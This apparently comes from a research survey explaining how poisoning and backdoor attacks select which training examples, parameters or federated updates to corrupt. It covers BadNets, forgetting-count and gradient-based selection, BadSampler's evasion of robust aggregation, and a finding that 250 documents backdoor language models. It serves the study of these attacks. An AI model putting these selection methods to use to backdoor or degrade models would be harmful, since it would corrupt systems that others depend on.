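# How poisoning attacks choose which examples, parameters and updates to corrupt

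## What poisoning is and what an attacker can choose

A poisoning attack corrupts a machine-learning model during training by tampering with the examples it learns from, the updates that participants send to it, or its parameters. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Outside the laboratory, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter.

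Attackers can seldom corrupt more than a small part of the training material, since corrupting more takes more effort and is easier to notice. The number or share of examples they can corrupt is the poison budget. For a given budget, the harm depends partly on which examples the attacker corrupts, but for years most researchers ignored this choice. Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, observed that almost every earlier attack of the kind they studied used randomly chosen examples, as if each contributed equally.

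### How training goes wrong

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable parameters. An image classifier, for instance, turns a picture into a label. A loss function measures how far its answers fall from the correct labels in the training data, and training searches for parameter values that make the average loss small. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeats one small step many times:

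θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the average loss and η for the step size. The gradient ∇L(θ) has one coordinate for each parameter and points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, so a step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Because L is an average over training examples, its gradient is too. Each example therefore contributes a small part of the step, and a poisoned example is one whose contribution helps the attacker.

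*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated this on a dataset of handwritten digits. The attacker draws a small mark in the corner of some training images, changes their labels to a chosen digit and returns them to the training set. The network learns to associate the mark with that label, as it would learn any other pattern in the data. It still classifies ordinary digits well but misclassifies those that carry the mark. The mark is called a trigger, and the hidden behaviour it sets off is a backdoor. The paper also put a backdoor in a classifier of US street signs, where mistakes could cause harm, using a sticky note as the trigger. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%.

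The attacker in *BadNets* was a contractor who trained the whole network for a client and could change anything. Most later work on choosing what to corrupt assumes a weaker attacker. In data poisoning, the attacker only adds or changes training examples, while in model poisoning, the attacker alters the parameters or their updates directly.

### Poisoning through updates

Model poisoning matters most in federated learning, a way to train one model on data that stays on many separate devices. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, describe it as a series of rounds. A central server sends the current parameters to a random selection of clients, which may be phones or hospitals. Each client computes an update from its own data and returns only the update. The server combines what it receives and starts again. In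 the simplest version, client i computes the gradient gᵢ on its nᵢ examples, and the server takes a weighted average over all n examples:

θ ← θ − η Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) gᵢ

In the version that became standard, each client first takes several steps by itself, and the server averages the resulting parameters.

An honest client with 1% of the data thus has a 1% weight in the result. A dishonest client can send any list of numbers instead of computing a gradient. If the server does not check the size of updates, one large update can outweigh all the honest ones together.

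Servers can therefore filter out unusual updates before averaging. Krum keeps the update that lies closest to its neighbours, while the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values at each coordinate. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that robust aggregation of this kind typically catches large outliers but may miss subtle manipulation. It also works less well when clients hold different kinds of data, because honest updates then look unusual too. Still, filtering gives the attacker a reason to limit how far each update strays from the rest, as well as how many clients to use.

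### Aims and labels

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, sorts data poisoning attacks by three aims. An untargeted attack raises the model's error across all inputs. A targeted attack makes the model fail on a few specific inputs, such as one particular photograph, without altering those inputs. A backdoor attack makes the model fail on any input that carries the attacker's trigger.

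The attacker's aim changes which examples are worth corrupting, so there is no reason to expect one ranking of examples to suit untargeted, targeted and backdoor attacks. To do untargeted damage, an attacker has to move the classifier's boundary between classes a long way, which tends to take many examples. The victim can also see this damage in ordinary accuracy figures. A targeted attack only has to change the boundary near the target, so the useful examples are likely to be those that the network represents as near neighbours of the target. A backdoor has to work whatever else the picture contains, which is a reason to poison a varied set of examples.

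Attacks also differ in whether the attacker changes the labels. The digit attack is dirty-label, so someone who looks at a marked 7 with the label 3 can see that the label is wrong. A clean-label attack changes only the inputs, which suits cases where somebody else assigns the labels. In NIST's example, anyone can submit malware files to a threat-intelligence service, but antivirus tools label them. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than dirty-label ones.

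The label regime also determines the candidate pool, the set of examples the attacker picks from. With dirty labels, the natural pool is everything outside the target class, since relabelling an image that already has the target label changes nothing. With clean labels, the attacker often has to pick from the target class, because only those examples pair the trigger with the label it is meant to predict. *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the two settings as different optimisation problems and does not use clean-label selectors as direct baselines for its dirty-label method.

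### The selection problem

Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, state the problem for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on a smaller dataset. Let C be the clean data, P the candidate pool and k the poison budget. The attacker must

choose S ⊆ P with |S| = k so that R(θ(S)) is as large as possible,

where θ(S) = the parameters that minimise the training loss on C ∪ S.

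R is the attacker's objective. For a backdoor it is usually the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For an untargeted attack it would be the error on clean inputs. Xia and colleagues formulate nearly the same problem for image classifiers, but also require accuracy on clean test data to stay above some threshold.

This is a two-level, or bilevel, problem. The outer level chooses S and the inner level trains a model on it, so the attacker must complete a training run to evaluate each choice. There are also far too many choices to try. With 900 candidates and k = 9, there are about 10²¹ possible sets, and trying them all at one training run per second would take about 30 trillion years. A practical attacker may manage a few hundred runs. The difficulty extends beyond neural networks. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* recounts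 that choosing the best labels to flip against older classifiers is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

All the practical methods are therefore shortcuts, and most of them replace R with something that takes less compute to evaluate. *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* (2023), for example, keeps the two levels but changes what the outer one optimises. It represents the selection as a mask over the dataset, which marks the examples to poison, and trains the mask together with a stand-in for the victim's model. Training adjusts the stand-in's parameters to lower the loss and the mask to raise it, so the mask selects examples that are hard to learn. The method assumes that a backdoor learned from hard examples will also fire on easy ones, which may well be true, but it doesn't measure R to check. Any method that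 ranks candidates by a substitute for R relies on a similar assumption.

Muhamed and colleagues held the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and found success rates between 3% and 80% depending on which poisoned set they used. The range spans three backdoor settings, so the spread within any one of them may be narrower. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the old assumption that the choice of examples hardly matters.

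### What can be selected, and by which rules

Surveys mostly classify attacks by how the attacker makes the poison. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists six such families, from simple heuristics to generative models. Choosing which examples to poison is a separate step. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) divides an attack into selecting clean examples, constructing poisoned versions of them and mixing those back in. It notes that earlier efforts to make poisoning more efficient had focused on construction.

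An attacker can choose which training examples, parameters or whole updates to corrupt. Training examples are the most studied of these. In model poisoning, the attacker can select single parameters, altering some coordinates of an update and leaving the others as honest training would have them. The attacker can also choose among whole updates, including whose update to corrupt. The rules for choosing fall into a few families.

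| Family | What decides the choice | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A uniform draw | The candidate pool |
| Simple rule | A visible property, such as class or length | The candidate pool |
| Difficulty | How poorly or unsteadily a model fits an example | A model for the same task |
| Magnitude | The size of a gradient, weight or update | Gradients or parameters |
| Influence | The estimated effect of adding an example on the loss for chosen test inputs | Usually gradients, and the test inputs |
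| Representation | Where a network's internal features place an example relative to others | A feature extractor, possibly a public one |
| Whole-set search | The measured or predicted success of a complete set | Many training runs, or a predictor built from them |

The rules overlap. Gradient size is a magnitude, but it is also one of the three classic difficulty measures that Li and colleagues mention, along with loss and forgetting events. A forgetting event occurs when a model gets an example right at one point in training and wrong at the next. Not every rule suits every object. Magnitude can rank examples, parameters and updates, but it makes little sense to call a single parameter difficult.

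A more important difference among the rules in the table is whether they score examples separately or consider them together. Most rules for examples use pointwise scoring, which scores each candidate separately and takes the highest scorers. This takes little compute, but examples interact in training. Two candidates that score well alone may be near-copies, in which case the second adds little. Yang and colleagues' main criticism of earlier selectors is that they can fill several places in a tiny budget with similar images. Representation-based rules can avoid this by choosing varied examples, and whole-set search avoids it by judging sets through finetune-and-evaluate runs.

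### What the attacker knows

An attacker can only use a rule for choosing what to corrupt if they have the inputs it needs. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the parameters, and can compute the victim model's gradients. NIST justifies assuming this much knowledge as a way to test a system against the worst case. That seems right for a defender, but it is less informative about what outsiders can do.

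More often, the attacker trains a proxy model on similar data, scores the candidates with it and hopes that the ranking carries over to the victim's model. According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, most black-box poisoning attacks up to that time relied on this transfer. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker with even less knowledge, who has the public training set and a public encoder (a ready-made network that turns images into features) but knows nothing about the victim's model or how the victim will train it. Muhamed and colleagues consider an attacker who sees no gradients but can run the fine-tuning and observe how well the attack worked.

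Authors use "black-box" loosely for several of these positions. Yang and colleagues apply it to an attacker who holds the entire clean training set, whereas NIST reserves it for one with minimal knowledge of the system. Two results labelled "black-box" may therefore depend on very different assumptions.

### How researchers measure an attack

ASR is the main metric for backdoors, but it means little without clean accuracy, the model's performance on inputs that have no trigger. A model that gave the attacker's answer to every input would have a perfect ASR, but anyone using it would notice the problem. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) also tests inputs with a similar but different trigger, to see how precisely the backdoor responds.

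The poison budget can be stated as a share of the training data or as a count, and the choice can change how easy a model seems to poison. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the budget was 0.04% of the dataset CIFAR-10, or 20 images. Souly and colleagues trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a simple backdoor in all of them, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Measured as a share, the budget makes the largest model look about twenty times easier to poison, even though the same number of documents was enough for every model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether fewer documents would be enough if they were chosen carefully.

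Durability is how long the effect survives once the poisoning stops. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data, ASR declined slowly, at different rates for backdoors that had all started with near-perfect ASR. A high ASR right after the attack therefore doesn't show how long a backdoor will last. In federated learning, honest clients keep overwriting the attacker's changes, and researchers measure a backdoor's lifespan in rounds after the attacker leaves. The coordinates where a change does the most damage may not be the ones where it lasts, and the method in *Neurotoxin* (2022) restricts which coordinates it changes. In a test where the attacker took part in every other round, the paper reports a lifespan of 51 rounds for this method, against 11 for the baseline.

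Selecting examples also takes computation, which papers do not always count. Yang and colleagues' method needs one pass of a public encoder over the data and a clustering step. Other methods train a proxy model once or ten times, or run hundreds of fine-tunings. An attacker with that much computing power could also draw many random sets and keep the best. To account for this, Xia and colleagues gave their search and random selection the same computing time, enough for three runs of the search or thirty random draws, and compared the best run of each.

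## Choosing examples by simple rules and by difficulty

### Random choice and rules that need no training

Random selection takes almost no computation and produces a set about as varied as the candidate pool. Several more sophisticated rules produce less varied sets.

Random choice is a noisy baseline because a small draw can be lucky or unlucky. *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* reports tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with a backdoor that makes the model label each class as the next one. With 0.432% of the images poisoned at random, the attack success rate averaged 40% over three trials, with a standard deviation of 14 points. At twice that budget, the deviation was under 3 points. Some of this variation probably comes from the training runs rather than the draw. Even so, at small budgets, a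 rule's advantage over random choice means little unless it is large or holds over many runs.

The next simplest rules use properties that the attacker can compute from the data with little or no training. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) compared one such rule with full optimisation in attacks on linear regression, which predicts a number (the response) from a weighted sum of features. The attacker adds points to the training data to raise the model's error on all inputs, and can set each point's features and response anywhere between 0 and 1.

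The optimisation attack starts from randomly chosen training points with flipped responses. It then moves each point in the direction that most increases the retrained model's error, refitting the model after each move. For linear regression there is an exact formula for this direction. In a simplified case, the part that concerns a poisoned point's response y is

∂W/∂y = (2/n) (f(x, θ) − f(x, θ′))

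where f(x, θ) = the poisoned model's prediction at that point, f(x, θ′) = the clean model's prediction, n = the number of clean training points and W = the average squared gap between the two models' predictions. If the poisoned line already lies above the clean one at x, raising y pulls it up further. The response therefore keeps moving until it reaches the edge of the permitted range. Jagielski and colleagues observed that the most effective points also had features near the corners of their range.

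Their statistical attack places points directly at the corners of the feature space. It draws points from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the training data, rounds every feature to 0 or 1, and sets each response to 0 or 1, whichever is further from the model's prediction. This was much faster than optimisation and slightly less effective, and the attacker needed only to query the model and estimate the mean and covariance. The optimisation attack, used against a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, changed the doses of three quarters of the patients by 93% on average.

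Jagielski and colleagues also tried many ways of choosing the features of the starting points and found that none improved much on a uniform random draw, perhaps because the optimiser moves the points anyway. An attacker who has to add a fixed trigger to existing images cannot move them this way, so the initial choice matters more.

Extreme points are also easier to filter out. The paper's defence, TRIM, repeatedly refits the model to only the points it predicts best. TRIM kept the error within 1% of a clean model's.

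One simple rule ranks images by high-frequency energy, meaning how much of their content is fine detail, such as edges and texture. The attacker can compute this from the pixels with a Fourier transform. Because the calculation does not use a network, it cannot account for what is hard for a network to learn.

### Forgetting events

Xia and colleagues measured difficulty by tracking forgetting events while a network trained on poisoned data. They took the idea from Toneva and colleagues, who found in 2018 that in ordinary training, examples a network repeatedly forgets shape the boundary between classes more than those it learns once and retains.

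For a poisoned example x′ with target label t, a forgetting event occurs at step s + 1 if

f(x′, θₛ) = t and f(x′, θₛ₊₁) ≠ t

where f(x′, θₛ) = the label the network gives x′ at step s. In practice a step is usually a full pass over the training data, and the score for each example is the number of such events over the whole of training.

In a test on CIFAR-10, the network never forgot 66.1% of the poisoned examples, forgot 17.0% once and forgot the remaining 16.9% at least twice. Xia and colleagues then removed poisoned examples, starting with the least forgotten, and retrained. Removing up to 40% barely reduced ASR, whereas removing examples at random reduced it from the start. Between 40% and 60%, ASR began to fall, even though the network had never forgotten any of the removed examples. Beyond 60%, it fell quickly. The examples that the network remembers easily are therefore largely redundant,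 but the attack still needs some of them. Li and colleagues repeated the test with a similar network and also tried the reverse order. Removing the most-forgotten examples first reduced ASR the most.

An attacker could use this by running a trial that poisons more examples than the budget allows, counting each example's forgetting events, and keeping the examples with the most. But a trial with twice the budget would still cover only a small part of the pool, such as 1,000 of 50,000 candidates on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 500 images.

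Scoring far more candidates in one pass doesn't work either. When Xia and colleagues increased the number of poisoned examples, the number the network never forgot kept growing, while the number it forgot more than once stayed about the same. They think this is because the trigger is easy to learn. With more copies of it in the data, the network learns the backdoor sooner and makes fewer of the mistakes that distinguish the candidates.

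### The Filtering-and-Updating Strategy

Xia and colleagues' solution, the Filtering-and-Updating Strategy (FUS), never poisons more examples at once than the real budget allows. It searches the pool over several rounds instead:

1. Draw a full budget's worth of candidates at random and poison them.
2. Train a network from scratch on the clean data and these examples, counting forgetting events for each poisoned example.
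3. Discard a share α of the poisoned examples, starting with the least forgotten.
4. Refill the set with new random candidates.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for N rounds and use the resulting set.

The main experiments used α = 0.5 and N = 10. On CIFAR-10, sets chosen this way reached the same ASR as random sets with 47% to 75% of the poison volume. At equal volume, their ASR was 2 to 5 points higher. Most of this advantage remained when the victim trained a different network or used different settings.

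At α = 1, the procedure discards every example each round, which amounts to random selection. In one setting this gave an ASR of 87.6%, compared with 92.3% at α = 0.3. As published, FUS ends by refilling the set, so at α = 0.5 half of the final examples are new random draws that no training run has scored. Li and colleagues tried reducing α from about 0.5 to 0.1 over the rounds, which leaves fewer unscored examples at the end. ASR rose only from 91.6% to 92.3%, so the unscored half seems to have done little harm.

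Xia and colleagues also tested whether the mix of classes explains why the selected examples work, in which case an attacker could copy the class proportions and skip the training. FUS tends to pick images from classes that resemble the target, such as cars when the target is "truck". Random draws with the same proportions did no better than ordinary random draws, so the class mix seems to be a by-product.

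Which examples work best also depends on the trigger. When Li and colleagues selected examples with one trigger and attacked with another, some sets still worked well and others did not. A forgetting count from poisoned training therefore depends on both the image and the trigger, and an attacker who changes the trigger may have to repeat the search.

### Curvature as a cheaper filter

FUS needs a full training run for every round, which soon becomes impractical for large models. Li and colleagues looked for a cheaper signal in the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply its slope changes as the input changes. Writing δ for the trigger, their measure is

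γ(x) = ‖∇ₓL(x + δ) − ∇ₓL(x)‖

The gradients are with respect to the pixels of the image x, not the network's parameters. A low γ means that adding the trigger hardly changes the slope of the loss. Once a network is trained, each score takes two gradient computations. Images selected by FUS had lower γ on average than random ones, which suggested that an attacker could rank images by γ directly.

That turned out to be wrong. The 500 images with the lowest γ gave a lower ASR than 500 random images, and so did the 500 with the highest. Curvature was more useful for narrowing the pool, as 500 images drawn at random from the 5,000 with the lowest γ did better than both random selection and FUS. Li and colleagues attribute this to variety, since the images with the very lowest γ are too alike.

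FUS++ combines the two ideas. The attacker trains once with random poison, computes γ for every image and uses it to select a pool ten times the size of the budget. The attacker then draws a poison set at random from this pool and runs one round of FUS on it. With the published settings, that round replaces only a tenth of the set, so FUS++ is mostly random selection from a filtered pool.

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, FUS and FUS++ both averaged an attack success rate of 92.3% over 16 training configurations, compared with 87.1% for random selection. FUS++ therefore mainly saved computation, since it needed two rounds where FUS used 15.

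The benefit also depended on the task. FUS++ improved ASR by only about one point on a classifier of news topics and by about three on a classifier of environmental sounds. A model that predicts a person's age has no correct label to forget, so Li and colleagues counted rises in the loss during training. The attacker wanted the model to answer "20" whenever the trigger was present. At the smaller of two budgets, the model's answers typically missed 20 by 3.7 years with random selection and by 2.0 years with FUS++.

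### Loss, confidence and learned selection

Forgetting counts require a record of the whole training run, whereas loss and confidence can be measured once. Confidence is the probability that the model gives to a label, and a low value marks a hard example. Confidence-driven sampling poisons the candidates about which a model is least confident. When Li and colleagues replaced forgetting counts with confidence in FUS, the best version averaged 91.4%, about a point below the best version with forgetting counts. Measuring confidence once, at the end of training, therefore kept most of the benefit over random selection.

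Learnable poisoning sample selection (LPS), the mask-based method in *Boosting Backdoor Attack*, uses the loss. For a given proxy model, there is a simple way to find the poisoned set with the highest loss. The attacker gives each image the score

s(x) = ℓ(x′, t) − ℓ(x, y)

where ℓ(x′, t) = the loss when the image carries the trigger and the target label, and ℓ(x, y) = the loss on the clean image with its true label. The attacker takes the same number of top scorers from every class except the target, trains the proxy for one more pass over the data, and ranks again. After 15 such rounds the search is finished. FUS, with the settings used for comparison, trains for 600 passes.

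The paper reports the following ASRs on CIFAR-10, where the victim's network was larger than the proxy:

| Attack | Selection | 0.054% poisoned | 0.216% poisoned | 0.864% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch, dirty-label | Random | 0.9% | 62.6% | 89.2% |
| | LPS | 0.8% | 76.4% | 91.6% |
| Blended image, dirty-label | Random | 8.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| | LPS | 9.1% | 64.6% | 97.5% |
| Signal pattern, clean-label | Random | 3.5% | 12.0% | 36.5% |
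| | LPS | 11.4% | 32.7% | 65.8% |

Selection mattered most at intermediate budgets. At the smallest budget, 27 images, it made no difference to the dirty-label attacks because they hardly worked. At the largest, it made little difference for the patch because random selection already succeeded about nine times in ten.

LPS succeeds partly because of its class quotas. Without both the equal shares and the exclusion of the target class, ASR in one patch attack fell from 81% to 71%. A random draw is roughly balanced across classes without a quota, but a ranking by difficulty can concentrate on a few classes, much as the ranking by curvature concentrated on similar images.

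LPS beat FUS in most of the paper's tests, even though the victim's network forgot the images chosen by LPS less often. This doesn't fit well with the theory behind FUS. A possible explanation is that the LPS formula subtracts the clean loss, so it favours images that the proxy easily recognises as their true class. These images are hard only in the sense that the trigger has to override strong evidence for another label. FUS instead selects images whose poisoned label the network learns unsteadily. Both kinds of difficulty can be useful to the attacker, so a high forgetting count is probably a sign that an example is useful rather than the reason it is.

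### Hard examples in clean-label attacks

In a clean-label attack, hard examples help because the network cannot easily fit their labels without the trigger. Suppose the target label is "truck" and the attacker adds a trigger to pictures of trucks. The network can classify an easy picture from the wheels and the cab. Once it does so confidently, the loss is close to zero and the picture has almost no effect on later training steps. If the truck is hard to recognise, the loss stays high for longer and using the trigger is the easiest way to reduce it. A network trained on many such pictures learns to rely on the trigger.

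Gao and colleagues applied this reasoning in *Not All Samples Are Born Equal* (2023), ranking candidates by loss, gradient norm and forgetting events. According to Li and colleagues, forgetting events worked best.

More recent work treats forgetting counts as a standard tool and tries to refine them. In *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) count forgetting events in a preliminary training run, before choosing what to poison, so one run can score every image in the target class. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, a single pass over a large pool failed because the trigger made every example easy. This problem doesn't arise in the preliminary run because its data contains no trigger.

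When 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, a clean-label patch attack had an ASR of 37% with random selection, 53% with selection by loss or gradient, and 72% with selection by forgetting counts. For a faint trigger that slightly reduces the number of colours in an image, forgetting counts raised ASR from 1% with random selection to 74%. The patch figures need some caution because another table in the paper gives 20% for what appears to be the same random attack. Even so, these gains are much larger than the few points that FUS added to dirty-label attacks.

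Wu and colleagues point out that an ordinary forgetting count ignores which wrong answer the network gave. An image of a truck that the network keeps mistaking for a car may say little about the boundary between trucks and birds, but the backdoor has to work on birds too. They therefore use a weighted count:

M(x) = Σₘ wₘ Nₘ(x)

where Nₘ(x) = the number of times the network mistook x for class m, and wₘ = a weight that is smaller for the more common mistakes. This raised ASR from 72% to 82% for the patch, and from 71% to 85% for a trigger blended over the whole image. Larger triggers worked best with more emphasis on varied mistakes, so the best ranking again depended on the trigger.

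The paper combines this ranking with a change to the trigger and a rule that needs no training and gives priority to images where the trigger is hard for a person to see. Hiding the trigger partly conflicts with making the attack succeed, since adding the visibility rule to the other two components lowered the patch attack's ASR from 86% to 78%.

Selection also matters less when the attacker poisons a larger share of the pool. Each of CIFAR-100's hundred classes makes up 1% of the training data. When Wu and colleagues poisoned a fifth of the target class with the patch, ASR ranged from 7% for random selection to 80% for one version of the weighted count. When they poisoned half of the class, the same two methods gave 51% and 84%. The poisoned share of the pool can therefore be as informative as the poisoned share of the whole dataset.

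*BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) applies forgetting counts to knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The attacker publishes a backdoored teacher and hopes that the backdoor passes to students that other people train from it. The attacker trains a clean teacher first anyway, so the counts need no extra training run. Wang and Zhao test the most-forgotten images against both random images and the least-forgotten ones, to see how each choice trades backdoor strength against accuracy on clean inputs.

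### Doing harm with unaltered examples

An attacker may be able to do damage without altering any examples. In *BadSampler*, Liu, Wang and Yuan (2024) consider federated learning in which an attacker controls at most a tenth of the clients and aims to do untargeted damage to the shared model. The attacker leaves the images and labels on these clients unchanged and chooses only which examples to train on and how often. Honest clients are supposed to sample their data uniformly, but the server seldom checks this.

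The simpler version of the attack scores local examples by their loss on a separate proxy model and trains only on a pool of the hardest. The other version learns what to sample through reinforcement learning, which rewards choices that raise the proxy's loss on validation data. At each step, it uses the distribution of the proxy's errors over training and validation data to select a level of difficulty, then samples mostly examples near that level.

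In a test with a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, the simpler version of the attack lowered accuracy from 59.1% to 40.9%, and the learned version lowered it to 39.8%. The strongest rival attack lowered it by only 7 points. Liu and colleagues also tested defences that filter or reweight updates. The attack still lowered accuracy by about 9 points against FLTrust, one of the strongest of these, which weights each client's update by how trustworthy it appears. Such defences look for abnormal updates, but the attack's updates come from ordinary training on real, correctly labelled data.

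The attack is meant to make the model worse on new inputs while keeping training accuracy high, so that nothing looks wrong. In the same test, however, training accuracy fell from 63.7% to 43.6% with the simpler version and to 49.2% with the learned one, which anyone monitoring it would probably notice. The learned version came closer to the aim on a larger network, ResNet-18, where training accuracy fell by about 4 points and test accuracy by about 10.

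## Choosing examples by gradient size and estimated influence

A training example changes a model only through its gradient, so an attacker can rank candidates by how their gradients would change the parameters. The simplest rule is to rank them by gradient size alone. Other rules also use an estimate of whether the change would help the attack.

### Size and direction

Let g be the gradient of the loss on a poisoned candidate x′ with target label t:

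g = ∇ℓ(x′, t; θ)

The gradient norm ‖g‖ is the length of this vector, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. In one step of gradient descent on n examples, the candidate shifts the parameters by −(η/n)g, so doubling the norm doubles the size of the shift. An example that the model already fits well has a gradient near zero and barely changes the parameters.

A long shift can still go in a useless direction. To check this, the attacker needs a second gradient, a = ∇A(θ), where A is the attacker's own loss, such as the average loss on triggered test inputs with the target label. For a small step, the candidate changes A by about

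ΔA ≈ −(η/n) a·g

The dot product a·g is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching coordinates. It equals ‖a‖ ‖g‖ times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a model has two parameters and a = (4, −3). A candidate with g = (3, 4) has a norm of 5, but its dot product with a is 12 − 12 = 0, so it moves the model a long way without helping the attacker. Another candidate, with g = (0.8, −0.6), has a norm of only 1, but its dot product with a is 5 and its cosine is 1. Ranking by norm would select the first candidate, while ranking by dot product or cosine would select the second. The dot product increases with both length and alignment, so one candidate with a huge gradient can outrank many that are better aligned. Ranking by cosine avoids this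 because cosine doesn't depend on length, but it can select candidates that barely move the model.

Gradient size may still be a reasonable guide for choosing examples in dirty-label backdoors. All the candidates carry the same trigger and target label, so their gradients probably point in similar directions.

### The Representation Distance score

Wu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, start from the gradient norm and approximate it by something much cheaper. Their Representation Distance (RD) score needs only the model's output:

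RD(x′) = ‖p − y‖

where p = the probabilities that the model gives to each class for the poisoned input, and y = the target's one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class.

If there are three classes and class 3 is the target, y = (0, 0, 1). If the model gives one image probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the difference is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) and the score is √1.34, or about 1.16. If it gives a second image (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the score is √0.06, or about 0.24. The attacker prefers the first image because the model is far from giving it the target label.

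Despite its name, the score does not compare positions in the network's internal features. It is a gradient size. A classifier first computes a raw number, or logit, zₖ for each class and then converts the logits into probabilities. For cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, ℓ = −log pₜ, and differentiating gives

∂ℓ/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

The vector p − y is therefore the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, and RD is its norm. The gradient with respect to the parameters is g = Jᵀ(p − y), where J contains the rate at which each logit changes with each parameter. RD leaves out J, so it does not reflect how strongly the parameters affect the logits of different images.

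RD also ranks images almost as the model's confidence in the target label would, because with ten classes it always lies between 1.05 and 1.41 times 1 − pₜ. The paper's main contribution is arguably that its search, which works like the Filtering-and-Updating Strategy (FUS), trains the scoring model only briefly in each round. On CIFAR-10 this took 60 passes over the data in total, compared with 300 for forgetting counts. On ScanObject, a dataset of scanned indoor objects, it took 100 instead of 750. Forgetting counts need longer runs because an example can be forgotten at most three times in six passes, so too many candidates tie.

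Despite its shorter search, RD matched forgetting counts on CIFAR-10 at the larger budgets and beat them at the smallest. On ModelNet40, a set of 3D shapes, it reached a similar ASR with nearly half the poison. Wu, Han and colleagues also trained the scoring model under different settings, which often differed from the victim's. At the smallest of five budgets on CIFAR-10, RD's average ASR ranged from 91% to 95% across these settings, compared with 86% for random selection. Neither RD nor forgetting counts worked as well on ScanObject, where the victim's model was also less accurate on clean data.

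However, the scoring model has to stop training early. When it trained for more than about 15 passes, the sets chosen by RD did worse than random ones. Wu, Han and colleagues think this is because the model has by then fitted the poisoned examples that affect it most, so those examples' scores have shrunk. The size of an example's gradient therefore depends partly on when the attacker measures it.

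In clean-label tests by Wu, Sun and colleagues, ranking examples by gradient size usually worked much less well than ranking them by forgetting events. With the faint colour-reducing trigger on CIFAR-10, gradient ranking had an attack success rate (ASR) of 38%, about half that of forgetting events. With the patch trigger on CIFAR-100, its ASR was 25%, compared with 59% for forgetting events, when the attacker poisoned a fifth of the target class. When the attacker poisoned half of the class, gradient ranking did slightly better, with 82% compared with 80%.

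### Influence functions

The dot product predicts the effect of a single step, but a victim trains for many steps, during which the other examples can move the parameters back. Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, estimate the effect after training has converged. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted them to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

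Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the average training loss L. The attacker adds the candidate with a small weight ε, so the victim now minimises L(θ) + εℓ(x′, t; θ). The minimum moves to θ̂ + Δ, where the gradient of this new loss must be zero. For small ε, that condition is approximately

0 ≈ ∇L(θ̂) + HΔ + εg

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Since θ̂ was a minimum of L, the term ∇L(θ̂) is zero. Solving for Δ and multiplying by the attacker's gradient gives

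Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g and ΔA ≈ −ε aᵀH⁻¹g

Adding one example to n others corresponds to ε = 1/n, so the attacker takes the candidates with the highest aᵀH⁻¹g. This score is the dot product of the candidate gradient g and the reference gradient a, weighted by the inverse Hessian H⁻¹. Koh and Liang interpret H⁻¹ as the resistance of the other training examples. A candidate has more influence if it moves the parameters in a direction that barely raises the loss on the rest of the data.

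This can change the ranking. In the two-parameter example, suppose the loss curves four times as sharply along the second parameter as along the first, so that H has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The candidate with g = (3, 4), whose dot product was 0, now scores 12 − 3 = 9, while the one with g = (0.8, −0.6) scores 3.65. The first component of (3, 4) helps the attacker and the second works against them, but the curvature from the other data reduces the second component's effect to a quarter of what it was.

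For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, one factor in the formula is the model's error on the candidate. RD measures the same error, which helps explain why badly fitted examples are often influential. RD lacks the formula's other factors, which account for the test inputs and the rest of the training data.

A Hessian for millions of parameters is too large to store or invert, so Koh and Liang approximate H⁻¹a directly with an iterative method. The attacker does this once and then needs only one gradient and one dot product per candidate.

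Koh and Liang checked the estimates by removing training examples and retraining. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation was 0.86, even though training had not converged.

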